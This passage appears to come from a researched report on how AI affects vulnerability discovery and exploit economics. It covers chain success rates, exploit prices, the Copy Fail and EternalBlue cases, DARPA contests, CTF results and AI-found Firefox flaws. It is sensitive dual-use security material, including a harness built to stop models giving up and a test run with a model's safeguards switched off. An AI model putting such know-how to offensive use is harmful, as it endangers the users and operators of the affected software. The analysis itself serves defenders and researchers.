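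This weakens the magnification. In the extreme case, half of all flaws are easy at every stage and the other half are impossible, so an attacker completes the chain 50% of the time rather than 6%. If better skill raises the share of easy flaws to 80%, the success rate also rises to 80%, which is only a proportional gain.

### Retrying in private

An attacker can install the target's software on their own computer and practise there. A failed attempt uses time and computing power, but the victim doesn't see it. The table shows how the chance of completing a four-stage chain changes when the attacker can make several independent attempts at each stage.

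| Chance per attempt | One attempt per stage | Two attempts | Ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2% | 1.7% | 63% |
| 0.5 | 6% | 32% | 99.6% |
| 0.8 | 41% | 85% | over 99.9% |
| 0.95 | 81% | 99% | over 99.9% |

With ten attempts, the attackers at 0.5 and 0.8 are almost equally likely to succeed, although the better one usually succeeds sooner. If attackers can tell when a stage has worked and need not repeat it, they need k/s attempts on average. The attacker at 0.5 then needs eight attempts and the one at 0.8 needs five, so being 1.6 times as good makes an attacker only 1.6 times as fast.

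Retrying helps this much only if each new attempt has a fresh chance of success. In *Stopping Is Not the Limit*, Kang, Gwon and Park (2026) tested this on Lee and Brumley's 41 flaws with two open-weight models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and MiMo-V2.6-Pro. By default, both models nearly always stopped before using their 2,000 turns. When the harness prompted them to continue, the average number of capabilities they demonstrated, out of 16, rose from 3.1 to 4.9 for DeepSeek and from 3.0 to 5.4 for MiMo.

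Most of the gains came early. DeepSeek's model added an average of 1.57 capabilities between turns 101 and 200, but only 0.04 between turns 501 and 600. Extra turns also helped it about twice as much on the 21 flaws that Mythos Preview had fully exploited as on the 20 that Mythos Preview had not. They seem to help most with problems a model can already nearly solve.

The models fell short partly because they gave up. When a long run filled a model's working memory, the model wrote a summary and started again from that, and the summaries often described some further step as impossible. Kang and colleagues had the model record such judgements as unproven, and made it start afresh whenever it began giving up repeatedly. On the 21 flaws, MiMo then achieved 67% of the possible capabilities over three runs, compared with 53% when it was only told to carry on. GPT-5.5 had reached 59% in Lee and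 Brumley's tests, but with only 300 turns per run. On these partial measures, a better harness and nearly seven times as many turns made up for a difference in skill.

Attackers can also prepare backups for parts of an exploit. The Hacker News' *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model to Build a $250,000 Chrome Full-Chain* (2026) describes an attack on Chrome that used three flaws. Researchers at the security firm XBOW built it by directing AI agents running a publicly available model. One version nearly failed because Google already knew about a flaw it used. XBOW had designed the exploit in swappable parts with backups ready, so it replaced that part and the attack worked again. The two-attempt column in the table applies to backups too. With an s of 0.5, one independent backup for each stage raises the chance of a complete chain from 6% to 32%.

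The original formula applies better when the attacker uses the exploit on a real victim. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that the attacker may get only one attempt, so buyers care a great deal about reliability. They describe a V8 flaw for which the publicly known exploits worked only some of the time. Mythos Preview built one that worked almost every time, using an approach that a human expert had dismissed as too complicated.

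Chaining flaws rewards skill more than proportionally when a weaker attacker cannot pass some stage however long they try, or when the finished attack must work the first time. Otherwise, a weaker but patient attacker can make up much of the difference with time and computing power.

### What buyers pay for parts and for complete chains

If few people can build complete chains, buyers should pay much more for them than for the parts. Two kinds of buyer publish their offers: software makers, through bounty programmes, and brokers, who resell exploits, mostly to governments.

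Apple raised its bounties in November 2025. It pays up to $300,000 to a researcher who runs code in the Safari browser's page-handling process and then escapes the sandbox, and less to one who stops before escaping. Continuing the chain to run unauthorised code with any privileges raises the reward to $1 million. The top reward is $2 million for a zero-click chain, and bonuses can take it past $5 million. Apple pays $1,000 for reports of low-impact flaws outside its bounty categories.

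Google pays up to $250,000 for a full Chrome exploit chain. Lee and Brumley report that Google pays $10,000 to the first person to submit a working exploit for a given V8 flaw, even if the flaw is already public. The full chain earns up to 25 times as much, partly because its builder also has to find new flaws.

Brokers offer more, according to the public price lists that TrendAI's *How State-Sponsored Actors Exploit Your Perimeter* compiled in early 2026. One broker, Crowdfense, offers $2 million to $3 million for a Chrome chain that starts with one click and ends with local privilege escalation, $5 million for a zero-click chain on Android, and $5 million to $7 million for one on an iPhone. Security Affairs quotes Crowdfense as saying it prices partial chains "proportionally", case by case.

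These differences fit the idea that chaining is a scarce skill, but they don't prove it. A buyer who wants to read the messages on a phone has little use for half an attack, so a complete chain would be worth more even if joining the parts were easy. Apple also sets its rewards by what the exploit achieves, regardless of how it does so. A better test would compare the price of a complete chain with the total price of its parts, but the public lists are not detailed enough for that.

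### Demand, secrecy and risk

Skill alone can't explain the difference between bounties and broker prices. Crowdfense offers eight to twelve times as much as Google for a Chrome chain. The XBOW attack that was awarded a bounty escaped the browser but didn't gain full control of the machine, which Crowdfense requires. That extra stage is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

Much of the rest probably pays for secrecy. Google fixes the flaws it pays for, but SecurityWeek reports that brokers typically resell them without telling the software's maker, so that the exploit keeps working. A seller who goes to a broker also gives up public credit, and may take on legal risk or worry about who will use the exploit. The buyer risks that someone else will find and fix one of the flaws the next day, breaking the whole chain. A buyer who fears this will pay less or insist on a chain with backups.

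Demand can move prices by itself. The Russian broker Operation Zero raised its offer for phone chains from $200,000 to $20 million, though phones had not become a hundred times harder to attack. SecurityWeek quotes the company as saying the increase was "due to high demand on the market". The company also said that the final customer was a country outside NATO. Any sellers who refuse to deal with such a customer would reduce the competition, which may also push up the price.

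At other times difficulty clearly affects the price. In 2019 the broker Zerodium offered more for a zero-click chain on Android than on an iPhone for the first time, $2.5 million against $2 million. Zerodium said better security had made full Android chains very hard and slow to develop, according to Security Affairs. Yet it cut its price for one-click iPhone chains in the same announcement, citing market trends. Crowdfense's top offer rose from $3 million in 2019 to $9 million in 2024, according to SecurityWeek's *Company Offering $30 Million for Android, iOS, Browser Zero-Day Exploits*. The increase could reflect harder targets, richer customers or both. These are all advertised offers, and actual sale prices may be lower.

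### A few people earn most of the money

Bounty records show that rewards are spread unevenly among finders, though the records mostly concern single flaws. Trail of Bits' *On Bounties and Boffins* (2019) summarises a study of bounty programmes run by Facebook and through the platform HackerOne. A small, prolific group sold flaws in many technologies and reported the most critical and best-paid ones. People in the top 1% submitted flaws to nearly five programmes on average. Positive Technologies published 2025 figures for another platform, where 43 people earned more than $13,000 and six of them earned more than $65,000. Apple has paid over $35 million to more than 800 researchers since 2020, an average of roughly $44,000 each, while several single reports earned $500,000.

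Wang, Banchio and colleagues (2025), in *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties*, analysed 957 flaws that 487 people reported to Google's main programme in 2023 and 2024. Most newcomers who submitted a report never found a genuine flaw. In July 2024, Google raised its top reward from $31,337 to $101,010. Reports of flaws in its most sensitive services rose from about six in the 18 months before the change to about 20 in the six months after. The number of newcomers barely changed, but a small group of them were much more productive than earlier newcomers.

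Experienced researchers also reported more of these valuable flaws after the increase. Wang and colleagues suggest that these researchers may always have been able to find them but had not thought it worth the effort. If so, part of what looked like a shortage of skill was a shortage of paid time. Full-time researchers will also out-earn hobbyists of equal ability, so unequal earnings are only weak evidence of high returns to skill.

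The labor needed to build a chain has since fallen. Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, who built XBOW's award-winning Chrome chain, estimates that before language models the same chain would have taken four people six to nine months. XBOW's first full chain took two months. Dolan-Gavitt and his AI agents built the award-winning one in six days in August 2026, and the AI charges were about $40,000. The six days followed months of preparation, and people still chose the targets, challenged the agents' results and decided which pieces to join. Crowdfense's published prices are older than this chain, so they may overstate how scarce the skill is now.

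## Using one exploit against many machines

XBOW's Chrome chain took months to prepare and build, but running the finished chain against a second computer would take almost no extra work. An exploit is a file or a short program, and a copy works as well as the original. Millions of machines run the same software, so an attacker can sometimes build one exploit and use it against a huge number of them.

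### How the cost per machine falls

If an exploit costs D to develop and c to use once, an attacker who uses it on N machines pays:

cost per machine = D / N + c

The table assumes a development cost of $1 million and a cost of ten cents per use.

| Machines attacked | Development cost per machine | Total cost per machine |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000.10 |
| 1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000.10 |
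| 100,000 | $10 | $10.10 |
| 10,000,000 | $0.10 | $0.20 |

Using the attack on a single target makes sense only against someone like a bank or a government, but using it on ten million machines is profitable if the average machine yields more than 20 cents. The cost per machine is this low only when the whole attack is automatic. If a person has to spend $100 worth of time on each victim, the cost per machine is at least $100, however many machines are attacked.

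Easy copying can make the returns to skill more than proportional when the more skilled attacker's exploit also works on more machines. If she is twice as likely as another attacker to build an exploit, and hers works on 80% of machines while the other's works on 20%, she can expect to access eight times as many machines. Easy copying alone doesn't have this effect. If both attackers have exploits that work on the same million machines, each gains a million times as much as from one machine, and the ratio between their gains stays the same.

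### Copy Fail

Copy Fail, a flaw in the Linux kernel, shows how widely one exploit can work. Taeyang Lee, a researcher at the security company Theori, suspected that the kernel's encryption code might mishandle the copies of files that Linux keeps in memory. Theori's AI tool, Xint Code, then searched all the kernel's cryptographic code in about an hour, and Copy Fail was the most serious flaw it found. The hour does not include Lee's earlier research, which determined what the tool looked for.

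The flaw lets an ordinary user change four bytes in the in-memory copy of any file they can read. Some of those files are programs that run with full privileges, so changing one can give the user control of the whole machine. The file on disk doesn't change, and the altered copy disappears when the machine restarts.

Im (2026) reported in *Copy Fail* that a single 732-byte script could do this on essentially every Linux distribution shipped since 2017. (A distribution is a version of Linux that a company or group of volunteers packages for users.) The script worked unchanged on Ubuntu, Amazon Linux, Red Hat and SUSE. The discoverers say a typical exploit of this kind needs adjusting for each distribution, depends on precise timing and succeeds in 30–80% of attempts. Copy Fail needs no adjustment and works the first time. For example, if an exploit is compatible with a tenth of all machines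 and works half the time, it succeeds on 5% of them, so one that is compatible with every machine and always works compromises 20 times as many.

This advantage came mostly from the flaw itself, a logic error whose effects don't depend on where code and data are in memory. Skill still matters, because a searcher who finds many flaws can pick the one that works on the most machines.

Copy Fail is a local privilege escalation, so it is useful only to someone who can already run code on the machine. Tenable's *Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431)* rates the risk highest for systems where several users or customers share one kernel, as they often do in cloud computing. Machines with the affected feature switched off were safe. An attacker can also add the script to the end of any exploit chain that gives ordinary access to a Linux server. If each stage of a four-stage chain has a 50% chance of success,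 replacing one with a stage that always works doubles the chance of completing the chain, from about 6% to 12.5%.

Theori reported the Copy Fail flaw on 23 March 2026, and the kernel's developers fixed it on 1 April. The exploit became public on 29 April. Two days later the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, added Copy Fail to its list of flaws that attackers are known to use. By then Microsoft had seen only limited use of the exploit, mostly by people testing the published script, according to SecurityWeek's *Exploitation of 'Copy Fail' Linux Vulnerability Begins*.

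### WannaCry and NotPetya

Two attacks in 2017 used EternalBlue, an exploit that needs no prior access to the target machine. It takes advantage of a flaw in the Windows file-sharing service. The US National Security Agency (NSA) had developed it and, according to the Washington Post, used it for more than five years. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published it in April 2017, a month after Microsoft released a fix.

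On 12 May, attackers released WannaCry, a worm that copied itself from machine to machine, encrypted people's files and demanded $300 to unlock them. The US and British governments later linked the attackers to North Korea. Within days the worm had infected at least 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. In England it disrupted around a third of hospital trusts, and the health service cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments. A security researcher noticed that the worm checked for a certain web address before spreading. He registered the address that same day, which stopped most of the infections.

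The attackers received only about $140,000 in ransom, or roughly 70 cents per infected computer. In a widely quoted estimate, the risk-modelling firm Cyence put the worldwide cost at $4 billion, or about $20,000 per computer. An exploit used against many machines can therefore do enormous harm while earning its user very little.

NotPetya followed on 27 June. The US and British governments blamed the Russian military. The attackers tampered with an update to a Ukrainian accounting program, which put their code inside the networks of companies that used the program. NotPetya then spread using stolen passwords and two leaked exploits, one of which was EternalBlue. The passwords let it enter machines that already had Microsoft's fix. It displayed a ransom demand, but victims had no practical way to recover their files. The shipping company Maersk had to reinstall 45,000 computers and 4,000 servers,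 and the White House put the total damage at more than $10 billion.

The people behind WannaCry and NotPetya did not need the skill to create EternalBlue, because they could copy it. Copying weakens the link between skill and power, since an exploit that only a few people could have built can become available to everyone overnight. A fix is just as easy to copy, but many machine owners are slow to install it.

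### What limits reuse

Machines that seem identical often differ in ways that affect whether an exploit works. WannaCry infected mostly Windows 7 computers. The older Windows XP had the same flaw, but WannaCry usually crashed XP machines before it could infect them. Settings can matter as much as versions. According to The Hacker News' *Linux Kernel TCP Flaw With 9.8 CVSS Score Affects Ubuntu, Red Hat* (2026), Anthropic used a severe flaw in Linux's networking code to take full control of servers running Multipath TCP, an optional extension that lets one connection use several network routes. If the exploit depends on that extension, it won't work on servers that don't use Multipath TCP.

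Crashes also attract attention. Early versions of EternalBlue crashed so many computers that some NSA staff called it "EternalBlueScreen", after the blue error screen that Windows shows when it crashes. Suppose an exploit crashes 30% of its targets, and the owners investigate one crash in a hundred closely enough to find the cause. The chance of discovery is then 0.3% per target, but it reaches 95% after 1,000 targets.

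Even an exploit that never fails can leave traces in logs or network traffic. Once defenders recognise the exploit, they can block it and the software's maker can write a fix. If each use has an independent chance d of exposing the exploit, and it stops working as soon as that happens, an attacker can expect to use it about 1/d times. With a 1% chance of exposure per use, that is 100 times, even if a million machines have the flaw. In this simple case, halving the chance of exposure doubles the expected number of uses.

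### Quiet use or fast use

An attacker can respond to this limit by saving the exploit for a few valuable targets, as the NSA did with EternalBlue. An attacker who accepts that defenders will discover the exploit can instead attack as many machines as possible before they can react. A worm suits this second approach because every machine it infects helps it spread. If the number of infected machines doubles every ten minutes, one machine becomes more than 260,000 in three hours.

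The better choice depends on what the targets are worth. If quiet use reaches 100 machines and fast use reaches 200,000, quiet use gains more only if its targets are worth over 2,000 times as much on average. A spy who wants one minister's messages may well value them that highly. A criminal who demands $300 from each victim would gain more from quiet use only if some of the 100 victims were rich enough to pay vastly more.

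Whether to use an exploit quickly or save it also depends on how hard it is to replace. An attacker loses little by exposing an exploit that takes a week to replace, but has good reason to save one that takes a year. If AI keeps making exploits easier to build, using them quickly should become more attractive, at least until defenders get faster too.

Governments face a related choice between reporting a flaw, which protects their own citizens, and keeping it secret so they can use it for spying. The United States has a formal procedure for making this choice. Soghoian (2026), a privacy and security researcher, argues in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that the procedure favours secrecy and probably doesn't cover weaknesses in the mathematics of encryption.

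### A weakness in shared cryptography

A weakness in the mathematics of a public-key algorithm is the extreme case of reuse. Computers on the internet rely on a small number of these algorithms to agree on a secret key over an open connection and to prove their identity to each other. Thousands of programs use the same algorithms, so a weakness in one affects every program that uses it, even if the programmers made no mistakes.

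Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026) that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased AI models. The companies said that the weaknesses "are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed", that they are not an immediate threat to the public, and that they do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are newer algorithms designed to withstand future quantum computers.

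The companies did not name the affected algorithms, and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They have restricted access to the findings and are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that the chief technical officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which the NSA had briefed, called the discovery new and valid.

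Outsiders have tried to identify the algorithms from an advisory that the NSA issued on 2 December. According to *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (2026) by Valsorda, a cryptography engineer, the advisory lists several older methods that operators of sensitive US government systems should look for. The list includes the 256-bit elliptic curves that protect much of the web, but not RSA, the oldest widely used public-key algorithm. Valsorda infers that the curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist at Columbia University, reads the advisory in much the same way in SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026). But Soghoian reports that the chief executive of Cloudflare, an internet company that received a briefing, advised people to assume that RSA is affected too.

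A weakness like this is much harder to fix than a coding flaw. The maintainers of one library corrected Heartbleed with a small change to its code, but a weak algorithm has to be replaced wherever it is used, and the computers at both ends of a connection must support the new one. Operators first have to find out which algorithms their systems use and decide what to do about equipment that cannot take updates (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). The US government's deadline for its own systems is 2030. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to finish switching theirs in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

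Replacing the algorithm also doesn't protect messages that someone has already recorded. Schneier (2026), in *NSA Urging Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, quotes the NSA's warning that adversaries are collecting encrypted information to decrypt later. They can decrypt it on their own computers, where the victim can't notice, so using the attack repeatedly need not expose it. How much this matters depends on how long the information stays sensitive. SMBlog contrasts government secrets that must be kept for 75 years or more with a person's Amazon purchases, which hardly anyone will care about by then.

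But an attack that works against everyone may still be expensive to use. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that three US agencies said the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". Valsorda suggests this could mean that the attack is barely practical and that few organisations could afford to run it. The cost per use, c, would then be high. If each key took $1 million of computing to break, breaking 1,000 keys would cost $1 billion, however cheap the method was to copy. An attacker would therefore choose a few valuable keys, such as one used to certify the identity of many websites. Valsorda expects attacks to improve, which would lower the cost of breaking each key and make more keys worth breaking.

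## What contests between automated systems show

Contests compare searchers more fairly than real attacks do, because every entrant gets the same software and the same amount of time. DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, has held two large contests for cyber reasoning systems, which find vulnerabilities and write fixes or exploits fully automatically. The finals were nine years apart, and by the second, entrants could use language models.

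### The Cyber Grand Challenge

Seven systems competed in the final of the Cyber Grand Challenge in Las Vegas on 4 August 2016. They played 96 rounds in just over nine hours, according to Lunge Technology's *Cyber Grand Challenge*. The organisers had written programs for the event and hidden flaws in them. With no human help, each system had to find the flaws, attack its opponents' copies of the programs and repair its own.

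The security researcher fuzyll (2016), in *The Only Winning Move*, pieced together the score for each program in each round:

score = 100 × availability × security × evaluation

- Availability ran from 0 to 1, and fell if a repair broke the program or made it use too many resources.
- Security ran from 1 to 2, and fell if opponents' attacks succeeded.
- Evaluation ran from 1 to 2, and rose if the system's own attacks succeeded.

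A perfect system would get 400 points. One that did nothing would get 200, or 100 if an opponent had a working attack.

Mayhem, built by the Pittsburgh company ForAllSecure, won the $2 million first prize with 270,042 points. By fuzyll's calculation, a system that did nothing would have scored 258,500 and come third. That estimate may be a little high, since some attacks that failed against repaired programs might have worked on unrepaired ones. But doing nothing would have avoided the points that systems often lost when their repairs damaged a program, and an unrepaired flaw lost points only if an opponent found it.

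Mayhem's final score also understates how well it performed at its best. In the round-by-round data, it scored about 24% more than the do-nothing system over 19 early rounds, which accounted for 97% of its lead. Over the whole contest, it scored only 4.5% more. It did nothing for about the last 30 rounds because it was taking too long to receive data.

Mayhem then played against 14 human teams in the hacking contest at the DEF CON conference. The organisers used the Cyber Grand Challenge format so that Mayhem could take part, according to LegitBS's *2016 DEF CON CTF Final Scores*. Mayhem came last with 72,047 points, though it had pulled ahead of human teams many times during the game (LegitBS, 2016). The next team had 73,368 points and the winners had 113,555. DARPA's programme manager had predicted that any finish but last would be "shocking" (DARPA, 2016). Mayhem's score was 63% of the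 winners', but the format gives so many points for doing nothing that the difference in skill was probably larger.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA ran the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025 with ARPA-H, the US government's health research agency. This time the systems worked on real open-source software written in C and Java. The organisers planted most of the flaws by hand. They modelled them on old N-days but made them new so that language models could not have seen them in training. The semifinal in August 2024 reduced 42 teams to seven, each of which received $2 million to improve its system.

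In the final, each system ran for about 143 hours without human help, with $85,000 of computing and $50,000 of language model credit. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, studied the finalists' code and the organisers' records. They describe 48 scored tasks based on 24 software projects, the largest of which had 4.9 million lines of code. In 16 tasks the system had to search a whole program, and in the other 32 it was told which recent change to examine. Eight tasks had no planted flaws, so a system could score on them only by finding real ones. In all, the systems analysed 54 million lines of code.

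They could earn points in four ways:

| Submission | Maximum points |
|---|---|
| An input that triggers a flaw, for example by crashing the program | 2 |
| A fix that removes the flaw and keeps the program working | 6 |
| A correct verdict on a warning from a static analysis tool | 1 |
| A bundle that correctly links submissions about the same flaw | 7 |

The first three lost up to half their value as the deadline approached, and an incorrect bundle lost points. The organisers also multiplied each task's total by an accuracy factor:

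accuracy factor = 1 − (1 − r)^4

Here r is the share of submissions that were accurate. A system that was right 90% of the time lost almost nothing, but one that was right 40% of the time lost 13%.

The contest did not require exploits, so it tested only part of what an attacker needs. In terms of expected access, it measured something like the number of flaws found, F, but not the chance of exploiting them, p.

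### What the systems found and fixed

Together, the seven systems found 54 planted flaws and fixed 43 of them. The table compares the final with the semifinal.

| | Semifinal, 2024 | Final, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws | 59 | 63 |
| Found | 22 (37%) | 54 (86%) |
| Fixed | 15 (25%) | 43 (68%) |
| Average time to submit a fix | 2 hours | 45 minutes |
| Real flaws found | 1 | 18 |

Some sources say that systems in the final found 77% of the planted flaws and fixed 61%. Those figures come from the award ceremony, where slides by DARPA's programme manager, Carney, put the number of planted flaws at 70 (*Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*). DARPA later corrected this to 63 in an editor's note to *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), but the numbers found and fixed did not change. The 68% fixed is a share of all 63 flaws, although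 the same announcement describes it as a share of those the systems identified. The systems fixed 80% of the planted flaws they found.

Better systems explain only part of the improvement since the semifinal. The semifinal had run the systems in a tightly restricted environment and accepted fixes only for flaws that a system had triggered itself. The final dropped both restrictions. It also used different flaws, and in some projects the organisers had made many of them easy to find in order to test repair.

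DARPA counted 18 real flaws, meaning ones that nobody had planted, and the teams supplied 11 fixes for them. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25, of which the systems had fixed 12.

DARPA's figure of about $152 is the average cost of a successful submission, which could be just a judgment on whether a warning was correct. Finding a flaw cost much more. The seven teams together spent about $359,000 on computing and language models, or roughly $6,600 for each planted flaw found, although they duplicated much of one another's work. The runner-up, the security company Trail of Bits, spent $39,600 and found 28 flaws, or about $1,400 each. These figures exclude the cost of building the systems.

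### Why some teams did better

The table combines the scores from Zhang and colleagues with spending figures from Trail of Bits (2025).

| Team | Total score | Points for finding | Points for fixing | Spent on language models | Spent on computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 392.8 | 79.6 | 171.0 | $29,400 | $73,900 |
| Trail of Bits | 219.4 | 52.4 | 100.9 | $21,100 | $18,500 |
| Theori | 210.7 | 54.3 | 101.6 | $11,500 | $20,300 |
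| Fuzzing Brain | 153.7 | 52.3 | 68.8 | $12,200 | $63,200 |
| Shellphish | 135.9 | 47.8 | 54.3 | $2,900 | $54,900 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 105.0 | 70.1 | 14.2 | $1,100 | $38,700 |
| Lacrosse | 9.6 | 1.5 | 4.9 | $631 | $7,100 |

Much of the difference came from how reliable the systems were. The organisers released the tasks in seven phases. Trail of Bits' system stopped working after the third and Theori's after the fourth. Team Atlanta, a group of universities and Samsung researchers, gained most of its lead after that. Lacrosse's system produced more than 1,200 inputs that triggered the same flaw, then ran out of resources and crashed. 42-b3yond-6ug came second for finding flaws, but a bug in how its system submitted fixes ruined its score for fixing them.

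Scoring strategy decided second place. Theori's system submitted answers more freely than Trail of Bits' system, and only 44% of them were accurate. Accuracy penalties took 16.3 points off Theori's score, and it finished 8.7 points behind Trail of Bits. Without the penalties, Theori would have come second and won $3 million instead of $1.5 million.

Zhang and colleagues ran a conventional fuzzer for up to six hours on each relevant part of the software, and it found 34 of the 63 flaws. It found 30 of the 40 flaws in C programs but only 4 of the 23 in Java programs, where inputs often have to follow complicated rules. The researchers made the task easier by running the fuzzer only on parts they knew contained a flaw. Even so, they concluded that a system that reliably applied basic techniques would have finished in the top three.

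The contest systems found 22 flaws that the fuzzer missed, probably mostly because they used language models. Fuzzing Brain's system used only ordinary fuzzing and language models, yet found several of the 22. The models could work out the structure of a complicated file, or how to get past a check that random changes would almost never satisfy. But 15 of the 22 flaws were in tasks that specified which change to examine, so they are weaker evidence of how well the systems can search a whole program.

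All the teams could use the same commercial models, so the scores are of little use for judging the models' skill. The Java results are the best guide to how well the teams used the models, because the organisers released almost all the Java flaws while most systems were still running. Theori scored highest for finding Java flaws, with 31.6 points, compared with 27.0 for Team Atlanta and 21.1 for 42-b3yond-6ug.

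### From planted flaws to real software

After the final, DARPA offered the seven teams another $1.4 million to find and fix flaws in important software. By March 2026 they had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Android, Linux and the SQLite database, and earned $830,000, according to Cybersecurity Dive. This is better evidence of practical ability than the final, since nobody had planted these flaws or guaranteed that any existed. The teams could also choose their targets and had months to work.

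The systems first needed changes so that they could write reports that people could read and handle software that did not come in the contest's standard format. Trail of Bits built an entirely new system to examine medical devices, whose makers often supply the compiled program without its source code.

Theori, which finished third in the contest with little more than half the winner's score, turned its system into a commercial product called Xint. Xint has found flaws in several widely used databases and in the kernel of Apple's operating systems, and Xint Code also found the Copy Fail flaw in Linux.

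### AI entrants in contests for people

In 2025 XBOW's automated system reached first place in HackerOne's US bug bounty ranking. It submitted nearly 1,060 reports, according to XBOW's *The Road to Top 1*. When the company published its account, organisations had fixed 130 of the flaws and accepted reports of another 303 that they had not yet fixed. Another 208 reports duplicated earlier reports by others, and 209 were only "informative". XBOW's staff reviewed every report before submission and helped interpret the bounty programmes' rules.

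The ranking is mainly evidence of speed and scale. Of the reports that organisations had rated in the previous 90 days, 6% concerned critical flaws and two thirds concerned medium or low-severity ones. XBOW's system could scan thousands of websites at once, which no human competitor could do. The ranking did not predict the firm's 2026 Chrome exploit chain, which required a very different kind of work.

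Capture-the-flag contests give a more direct comparison with people. Players solve security puzzles to find a short piece of hidden text, the flag, which proves they have succeeded. *From mayhem to multi-agent hackers* (Shapira, 2026) describes a contest in March 2025 in which four of seven AI agents solved 19 of the 20 puzzles. The best of them came 20th among 403 registered teams. In a larger and more varied contest that year, the best of the same agents solved only 20 of 62. Anthropic reports that its model Claude also solved 19 of 20 in the March contest, but none in the harder PlaidCTF three weeks later.

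In a November 2025 hacking contest, AI helped weaker teams most. *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that teams using AI solved the 36 puzzles at 3.2 times the rate of human-only teams, but that the ratio was only 1.7 among the top 5% of teams. The top AI-assisted teams worked three to four times faster than the top human-only teams, but the best of them solved 32 puzzles, while one human-only team solved all 36.

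Shapira gives average solve rates of 27% for the top AI-assisted teams and 16% for the top human-only teams. Most of these teams had plenty of puzzles left to solve, so running out of puzzles does not explain why the ratio shrank. It seems more likely that AI was supplying skills that the best players already had. But teams chose whether to use AI, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

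Results in 2026 have been stronger but still uneven. At the BSidesSF contest, a team whose system ran several AI models on each puzzle solved all 52 and placed first of 688 teams, winning on a tiebreak against 15 others that also had the maximum score. In July, an AI entrant placed only 18th in the general division of Codegate, a South Korean contest, according to 유 (2026), in *해킹대회 첫 출전한 'AI해커' 성적표 18위···사람 넘기엔 아직*.

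Human and AI teams are also becoming harder to distinguish. Pogorelec reports that 17 of the top 25 teams in another 2026 contest had registered AI agents. Fifteen teams solved every puzzle, compared with two in 2024, though the puzzles had also changed.

The newest models are also reaching the limits of formal tests. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reported on 2 December that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, with its safeguards switched off, solved the UK AI Security Institute's hardest hacking test in all 12 attempts. A more capable model could not have had a higher success rate.

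### What the scores hide

Contests can show that a system is good enough to find certain flaws, but they are much worse at showing how much an attacker would gain from additional skill.

A fixed set of planted flaws limits how high a system can score. The seven finalists in the AI Cyber Challenge together found 54 of 63, so a perfect system could have found only 17% more than all of them combined. Each flaw was worth at most 2 points, regardless of how serious it was or how hard it was to find, so an input that triggered Copy Fail would have earned no more than one that crashed an obscure image viewer.

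Contest scores also count flaws that would be useless to an attacker because the maintainers would already have fixed them. An attacker with all seven contest systems would find 54 flaws in the contest software, only 1.6 times as many as the 34 that an attacker with the ordinary fuzzer would find. If the maintainers had already used the same fuzzer and fixed those 34 flaws, the attacker with the fuzzer would find none, while the attacker with the contest systems would still find 22.

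Rewards for fixing flaws also make it harder to see the value of finding difficult ones. Team Atlanta beat Trail of Bits by 173 points, but only 27 of those points came from finding flaws. The rest came mostly from fixing them and linking the submissions correctly. The scoring suited DARPA's aim of helping defenders, but it makes the final ranking a poor measure of how dangerous each system would be to an unprotected target.

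Short deadlines favour speed over persistence. Systems had 12 hours to search a whole program and six to examine a change, and late answers earned less. Lohn and Jackson's creative searcher needed years to catch up with their fast one, so a contest lasting hours would rank the fast one higher and be almost no help in estimating how many flaws each could eventually find.

Contests on real products avoid some of these problems. At Pwn2Own, researchers win money by attacking current commercial products with zero-days. In May 2026, they used 47 zero-days and earned $1,298,250 (Childs, 2026, *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026*). The winning team took $505,000, more than twice the second team's $242,500, which was more than twice the third team's $95,750. In the AI Cyber Challenge, the best score for finding flaws was only 1.7 times that of the sixth-best team. Earnings at Pwn2Own may reflect skill more fully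 because harder targets pay more and nobody has planted the flaws. But teams can prepare for as long as they like and enter several attacks, so the winner may also have put in far more work.

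## What AI models of rising skill have found

An AI developer can run an old model and a new one on the same software, with the same tools, and compare what they find. This is the best available way to measure a returns curve, because the two models can get equal time, unlike the teams at Pwn2Own, and real software has no fixed set of planted flaws to cap the better model's score. But developers have seldom kept everything except the model the same.

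### Two models on Firefox

Mozilla's Firefox browser is one of the most thoroughly tested open-source programs in the world. Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security*, describe how they used Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 to search it for security flaws early that year. They first had the model look for old flaws in old versions. It found a high percentage of them, but some might have been in its training data, so they turned to the current version, where any flaw it found would be new.

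The model reported its first flaw after 20 minutes. By the time Anthropic's staff had checked and submitted it, the model had produced fifty more distinct inputs that crashed the browser. Over two weeks, the model went through nearly 6,000 code files, and Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 reports. These included 22 vulnerabilities, 14 of which Mozilla rated high severity. Anthropic notes that 22 is more than all finders combined had reported in any month of 2025.

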